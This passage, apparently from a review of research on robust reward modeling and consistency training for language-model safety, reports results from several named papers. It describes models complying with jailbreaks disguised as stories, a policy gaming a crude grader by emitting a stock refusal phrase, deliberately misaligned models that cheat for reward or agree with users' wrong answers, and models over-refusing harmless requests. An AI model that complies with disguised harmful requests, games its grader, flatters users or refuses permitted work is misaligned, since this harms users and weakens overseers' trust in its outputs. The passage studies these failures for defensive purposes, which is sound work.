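| Gemma-2-2B | 50.2% | 50.1% | 60.0% |

Crome's overall accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher than the ordinary model's. Reward models that read both answers together showed similar safety gains. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on new examples from the collection used for training (74.0% against 74.6%), but more accurate when the researchers reworded or reformatted the test pairs (69.8% against 61.5%). We would expect this pattern from a model that relied less on some useful but unstable features.

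A harder test is to let the reward model choose which response users see. A language model wrote several responses to each harmful prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest.

| Responses to choose from | Harmful result, ordinary | Harmful result, RRM | Harmful result, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

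Crome had the lowest rate of harmful responses throughout, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. But with all three reward models, the rate rose when there were more responses to choose from. This means that even Crome, despite its high accuracy on benchmark pairs, tended to favor harmful responses to these prompts.

In ablations that removed or replaced parts of the method, every version with ties was more robust than a version with only the improved and degraded answers. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench results, and ties with matched content did best on reworded pairs. No version had ties alone, so the experiments don't show how much of the safety gain came from the rewritten answers, which could have helped simply by passing on information about good answers from a stronger model. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter,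 models that take both answers as input together still scored 83.5% on safety, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary model.

### CausalRM

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the model instead of the data. A language model represents a prompt and response as a long list of numbers. Their method, CausalRM, compresses these into 128 "causal" numbers, which determine the reward, and 512 "non-causal" numbers, which are supposed to hold everything irrelevant. The objective is

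$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1 K_{\text{causal}}+\lambda_2 K_{\text{non-causal}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

- $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss, calculated from the causal numbers alone.
- The two $K$ terms penalize each set of numbers for carrying information, so that only useful information is worth keeping.
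- $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly the two sets together reproduce the original list. It discourages the model from throwing information away.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the preference loss of an adversary, a second predictor that sees only the non-causal numbers. The adversary tries to predict people's choices, and the model tries to make that impossible.

The training method doesn't specify which features are irrelevant. If apologies predict people's choices, the adversary can use any trace of an apology among the non-causal numbers, so training removes that information from them. The reconstruction term then favors keeping it among the causal numbers, where it can affect the reward. Only the information penalty discourages this, and a feature that predicts choices well may lower the loss by more than the penalty raises it.

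Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, InfoRM, which has an information penalty but only one set of numbers, and GoalRM, which adds an objective that helps separate preferred from rejected responses. They trained all four on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For a second experiment, they planted a spurious feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. A rule that used only this phrase, and guessed when both responses or neither had it, would be right on 80% of training pairs. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses.

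| Safety test | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic harmlessness | 73.8% | 74.7% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (not used in training) | 57.8% | 59.3% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Anthropic harmlessness, planted phrase | 62.1% | 64.3% | 69.8% | 73.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, planted phrase | 54.6% | 55.3% | 57.4% | 62.0% |

On the original data, CausalRM's safety gains over the standard model are only 1.4 and 3.1 points. Its resistance to the planted phrase is much more impressive and suggests that the information penalty can be enough to exclude a simple stock phrase.

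The ablations support that explanation. On the altered helpfulness and harmlessness tests, the full method averaged 70.6%. Removing the adversary reduced this to 67.3%, and using a single set of numbers, as InfoRM does, reduced it to 66.8%. Removing both information penalties reduced it to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether CausalRM responds to relevant features. When they changed the final answer of a correct math solution to a wrong one, CausalRM gave it a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. They ran no equivalent test for harm, such as changing a refusal to compliance while keeping the surrounding wording.

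They then trained language models on the rewards and had another language model judge the responses. On the harmlessness prompts, the judge chose the CausalRM-trained model's response in 56% of cases and that of the model trained with the standard reward model in 13%. They told the judge to pick the response people would prefer, though, rather than the safer one.

### Specified and discovered invariance

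IRM finds which features to ignore by comparing environments, so it can't learn to ignore mentions of the identity group if they accompany abuse equally often on every training forum. A developer who already believed that mentions were irrelevant could instead write pairs of comments that differ only in the mention and give both comments in each pair the same abuse label, which would work even with data from a single forum.

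This is specified invariance. It doesn't require many varied environments, which are rare in harm data, but the data can't correct a mistaken belief about which features matter. Crome specifies invariance through its tie labels and its list of what matters. CausalRM specifies only that some information should be irrelevant, and uses the preference data to determine which. Its identifiability theorem assumes several environments, but its training procedure doesn't use any.

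Listing the features that matter, rather than those that don't, avoids the need to foresee every spurious feature. The list also has to suit the question. In Crome's worked example, a user asks for a table of causes of global warming, and the language model includes "format" among the five attributes it lists. Elsewhere the paper treats formatting as a typical spurious feature, which is also reasonable because format matters in the example only because the user asked for a table.

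### When the specification is wrong

Tone is often irrelevant to an answer's quality, but sometimes it does harm. Suppose a teenager asks whether self-harm scars fade, and two answers give the same medical facts, one kindly and one with contempt. If the list contains only accuracy, completeness and clarity, a tie between answers with matched content would train the reward model to score these two equally. People's original choices might have favored the kind answer, but the tie would count against that preference, as it did against the apology. Srivastava and colleagues describe a polite opening to a medical answer as potentially spurious, which is fair for "Sure, I can help you with that." Neither they nor Yang and colleagues tested cases where the tone itself does harm.

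There is evidence about a different mistaken specification. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, assume that a good response fits the intention behind the prompt. Their method, CARP, tries to reconstruct the prompt from the response and uses the error $s$ as a measure of how far the response strays. For a preferred response $c$ and a rejected response $d$, the loss becomes

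$$-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_d+k\,(s_c-s_d)\big).$$

If the preferred response strays further from the prompt than the rejected one, the $k$ term already supplies part of the required margin, so training puts less pressure on the reward model to score the preferred response higher. This is sensible for most questions, but when the user intends to hurt someone, the right response is usually a refusal, which can look off-topic.

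With Gemma-2-9B, CARP raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8% but lowered safety accuracy from 89.7% to 88.2%. With Gemma-2-2B, overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5% and safety accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. Safety accuracy fell despite a safeguard that switched off the adjustment when a preferred response looked especially off-topic. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict.

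RRM did even worse on safety in Lu and colleagues' tests, at 81.0% and 68.9%. This result is weaker evidence against tie labels, because they had to modify RRM to use tie labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. In Srivastava and colleagues' six comparisons, RRM improved safety accuracy four times, lowered it once and left it almost unchanged once.

A correct specification can also go wrong in practice. Length shouldn't decide whether a math answer is right, and developers of several newer reward models selected their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models now penalize length so much that they prefer short wrong answers to long correct ones. Flattery was harder to remove, because when the researchers deleted the part of a model's representation associated with agreeing with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong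 suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

A developer who leaves the specification to a language model adopts that model's idea of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several models' assessments of the same responses on six aspects of safety. One model judged most answers in regulated fields unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the others were more lenient. Before training, a developer could show people a sample of the proposed ties and ask whether the two answers in each are equally good, which they would probably deny for the answers about scars.

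## Keeping language models' safety decisions stable across wording

A model may refuse a harmful request made directly, then comply when the same request is presented as part of a story. Models also refuse some harmless requests after accepting close paraphrases of them, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a way to measure how often this happens. In both cases, the person wants the same thing under either wording, so the model's decision should be the same.

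Keeping safety decisions stable across wordings is another specified invariance, with the wordings as environments. IRM is hampered by a shortage of environments because harm labels rarely come from many sources, but a language model can write any number of versions of a request. Developers still have to make sure that each version keeps the original intent, which adding "for my roommate's coffee" to a question about a poison would change.

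### Copying the answer to the plain request

If a model already refuses the direct version of a request, that refusal can serve as the training target for disguised versions. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They kept only requests that the model refused in direct form but answered in disguised form, then trained it to refuse the disguised versions too. On one test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

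The model also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful. A second version of the method, which trains the model to match its internal state across the two prompts rather than its words, caused a smaller drop but stopped fewer attacks. The results for attacks and for harmless requests are each averaged over two tests.

| What has to match | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
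|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Internal state | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Irpan and colleagues deliberately left harmless requests out of the training to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that including such requests would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

A model trained on fixed answers may simply memorize the disguises it has seen. In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model instead writes a fresh answer $y$ to the disguised request at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request and scores that answer word by word. Training reduces the average of

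$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{disguised request}) - \log \pi_T(y \mid \text{plain request}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives its answer and $\pi_T$ the probability that the frozen copy gives it. An answer that the copy would almost never give to the plain request therefore becomes less likely.

Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of new harmful requests when the model had no defense, and on almost none after this training. For the older method with fixed answers, the attacker's success rate was 5% according to the results section, but the abstract implies 13%. The older method also reduced one model to single-digit scores on three tests of general ability.

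### How V-REx can make the better answers worse

These methods trust the model's answer to the plain request. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, look for a more reliable reference in answers that a program can check. A program can grade answers to a multiple-choice question about a harmful request, but an open-ended answer needs another language model as its grader, which the model in training can learn to fool. For each underlying request, they write a group of prompts that includes both "anchors", whose answers a program can check, and open-ended prompts, some of which disguise the request.

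A developer could treat the two types of prompt as environments and apply V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the error between them. Let $R_a$ be the error on anchors and $R_o$ the error on open-ended prompts. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the objective is

$$L = \tfrac12 (R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2 .$$

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient:

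$$\nabla L = \tfrac12\big[1 - \lambda (R_o - R_a)\big]\nabla R_a + \tfrac12\big[1 + \lambda (R_o - R_a)\big]\nabla R_o .$$

Early in training the model usually does better on anchors, so $R_o - R_a$ is positive. The second bracket is then positive, and training reduces the open-ended error, as intended. But if $\lambda$ is larger than $1/(R_o-R_a)$, the first bracket is negative and training increases the anchor error. Wang and colleagues prove that in this case, unless the two gradients lie along the same line, some change to the parameters improves the objective while increasing the anchor error.

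Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of anchors and 40% of open-ended prompts, and $\lambda$ is 10.

| | Anchor error | Open-ended error | V-REx objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 40% | 0.475 |
| Anchors get worse | 30% | 40% | 0.375 |
| Open-ended answers improve | 10% | 20% | 0.175 |

The last row scores best under V-REx, but the middle row also scores as an improvement. Making a model worse at multiple-choice questions may be much easier than making it better at open-ended ones, especially with an unreliable grader. The same weakness appeared earlier with noisy labels, where V-REx rejected the causal rule because the rule's errors differed between environments.

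### The anchored penalty

Wang and colleagues' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization, replaces the variance with

$$\lambda\,\big(R_o - \operatorname{sg}[R_a]\big)^2 .$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat $R_a$ as a fixed number when calculating the gradient. The gradient of the full objective becomes

$$\tfrac12 \nabla R_a + \big[\tfrac12 + 2\lambda(R_o - R_a)\big]\nabla R_o .$$

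The anchor term now always has a coefficient of one half, so the penalty can't reduce the gap by raising the anchor error. In the example, V-REx gives the anchor term a coefficient of −1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors could still get worse as a side effect, since the same parameters produce both kinds of answer.

The penalty also applies when the open-ended answers seem much better than the anchors. The second coefficient then turns negative, and training pushes the open-ended score back down on the assumption that the model has fooled the grader, even if the improvement is real.

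To test this feature, Wang and colleagues replaced the grader with a crude rule that gave full marks to any open-ended answer containing a stock refusal phrase. The model with ordinary training learned to produce the phrase, and a stricter judge still rated its answers poor. The model trained with the anchored penalty also learned the phrase, but the same judge rated its answers much higher.

### The Qwen experiment

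For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics together. The base method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above their average. They added either V-REx or the anchored penalty to this method. A group of variants counts as correct only if the model handles every one correctly.

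| Training | Single prompts, familiar | Whole groups, familiar | Single prompts, new | Whole groups, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.92% | 71.15% | 73.04% | 13.73% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82.15% | 35.40% | 62.25% | 8.82% |
| GRPO with anchored penalty | 98.46% | 84.62% | 88.24% | 60.78% |

The percentages for new prompts are consistent with a test of 102 groups of four prompts each. If so, GRPO got every prompt right in 14 groups, V-REx in 9 and the anchored penalty in 62. The groups that GRPO failed had only 1.25 wrong answers on average, so most failed because of a single variant. An attacker needs only one wording that works, so the group score is more relevant for harmful requests.

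The anchored penalty also helped with a second reinforcement-learning method, GSPO, raising the group score on new safety prompts from 16.67% to 63.73%. In mathematics, where a program can check most answers, V-REx did little damage, which fits the explanation that unreliable grading causes the problem. The anchored penalty was also less useful in mathematics, and with GSPO it lowered the group score on new problems from 54.87% to 51.33%.

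The proof may not explain why V-REx did badly on safety. Safety rewards in this experiment ranged from −2 to 3.75, so the gap could not exceed 5.75. By the formula above, $\lambda$ would have to be more than about 0.17 to push the anchors in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues set the weight of their own penalty to 0.0008. GRPO rescales rewards, so the comparison is rough, but if V-REx had a similar weight, something else probably caused its poor safety results. V-REx's group scores on familiar safety prompts are also odd because, unlike every other model's, they don't correspond to a whole number of groups out of 104.

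Wang and colleagues created the new, out-of-distribution prompts by using different language models to write them and different procedures to construct them. This fairly tests whether the model depends on a particular style of prompt, but it doesn't test whether the model recognizes a kind of harm that was absent from training.

The reported results also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. The safety requests came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so an overly cautious model could still score well on the open-ended prompts. I would want to know this refusal rate before using the method in a product, given how much Gemini's helpfulness fell.

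### Roles and personalities

Developers often give a model a role or personality in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, Cao (2026) found that even innocent roles and personalities, such as being a pediatrician or being agreeable, changed which requests three small models refused.

Cao's remedy starts by measuring how each of 12 traits shifts a model's internal state when it reads harmful requests. In all three models, four directions accounted for 77% to 79% of the variation between these shifts. Training then compares the model's state with a trait to the original model's state without one, and penalizes differences only along those four directions. The training data includes 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, so the model can't meet the objective just by refusing everything.

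This table shows results before and after training. A flip means that adding a trait changed the decision on a request.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Flips, harmful | Harmless requests refused | Flips, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.4% → 77.8% | 12.4% → 5.7% | 14.0% → 15.5% | 11.4% → 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9% → 97.4% | 9.1% → 4.0% | 22.0% → 23.0% | 21.0% → 7.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 77.0% → 91.8% | 18.1% → 4.7% | 25.4% → 24.1% | 20.3% → 7.7% |

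Flips fell by more than half everywhere, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.5 points. The choice of directions mattered, since the Llama model refused 22.0% of harmless requests when Cao used four random directions. On three traits left out of training, flips fell by 45% to 66%, although each belonged to the same broad family as some of the training traits.

The rise in refusals of harmful requests is harder to explain, because the training only teaches the model to match what it already did without a trait. Cao suggests that the changes also stabilized how the model handles harmful requests when no trait is present. That is plausible, but it would mean that consistency alone doesn't explain the gain.

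A role can also affect which decision is right. A system prompt that describes a pharmacist's assistant suggests who the users are, so a question about lethal doses may deserve a fuller answer. Cao's objective treats any such difference in answers as an error.

### Guard models and paraphrases

Guard models are also sensitive to wording. In *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

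Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase responses, then trained six guards to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. No person labeled the sets, so the target score had to come from the guard's own scores. If a guard scores five versions of a harmful response at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95, where higher means safer, the average is 0.55, and training toward that average would teach the guard to call all five safe. In the experiments, averaging made the guards very consistent, partly by pushing scores toward "safe," but it also made them less accurate.

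The method that Pinneri and Louizos prefer checks whether a few unusual scores skew the set. If the unusual scores are high, it uses the 25th percentile as the target, which is 0.3 in the example. With this rule, the average rate of label flips fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Five of the six guards also became 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate on a separate set of responses labeled by people, and the sixth guard's accuracy barely changed.

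The effect on harmless text was mixed. Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on styles that were not in their training data, including legal language and pirate talk. They took the responses that a guard had confidently classified as safe and measured the proportion with at least one paraphrase that the same guard classified as unsafe. This proportion fell for three guards but rose for the other three, including the larger Granite Guardian model, where it went from 18.9% to 26.9%.

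Models could also become more consistent and still be inaccurate. The smaller ShieldGemma model had the largest improvement in consistency, with its flip rate falling from 35.0% to 6.5%, but it was still right only 49.1% of the time. Before training, Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so it called both unsafe, although both look harmless without more context.

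### Comparing answers from several perspectives

Lopez-Paz proposes looking for invariance when a model answers a question, rather than during training:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant details might change its answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of those perspectives, with its reasoning.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and give that as the final answer.
4. Optionally, train the model on the result.

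Given a list of symptoms, the model might answer from the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. Unlike the common technique of asking the same question repeatedly and taking a majority vote, this changes the context each time and lets the model compare the reasoning as well as the conclusions. If the answers share nothing, Lopez-Paz thinks the model should decline to answer.

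Lopez-Paz only sketches the proposal and reports no experiments. It seems best suited to factual questions about harm, such as whether two medicines are dangerous together, because he recommends a different procedure for normative questions with no common core. If the proposal were used to decide refusals, a model that declines whenever its perspectives disagree may refuse many harmless requests that look alarming from one of them.

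### Consistent mistakes and new kinds of harm

Suppose a model misjudges one request in 30% of its wordings and another in 70%. If training makes it give its majority verdict on each request for every wording, it will always be right about the first and wrong about the second. Its decisions will no longer vary with wording, but its average error rate will still be 50%.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this risk on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. The training usually reduced both cheating on tasks to earn reward and broad misbehavior that had spread from narrow bad examples. But it usually made models more likely to agree with users' wrong answers. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made models less likely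 to do so.

Irpan et al. and Han et al. both found that consistency training made models less likely to agree with a user's answer. Africa and Mani's result may differ because their models had already learned to confirm whatever answer a user gave. They argue that consistency training tends to remove faults that vary with the wording and strengthen those that don't. They also trained some models to rely on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews, and consistency training had little overall effect on that reliance.

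The model may get even the plain request wrong when the kind of harm is new. If it hasn't learned that a new drug is lethal when combined with alcohol, it may give the same bad advice in every wording, which would count as a success under a flip rate. Irpan and colleagues avoided training on such cases by keeping only requests that the model already refused when asked directly. Wang and colleagues' group score checks whether answers are correct, but someone must decide the correct answers for their anchors in advance.

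Han and colleagues came closer to testing how models handle new harms. They trained models to mention relevant safety facts without a reminder, using a set of 104. One fact was that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The frozen copy saw the fact in its instructions, while the model in training saw only a question, such as a request for a toddler's snack recipe. The test questions covered different areas of safety than the training questions. The new method outperformed training on fixed answers for two of three models and matched it for the third, though one model became more reluctant to answer harmless questions.

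This is evidence that a habit of looking for hazards can carry over from one area to another. But Han and colleagues say the method adds no new knowledge, so it can only help a model use facts it has already learned.
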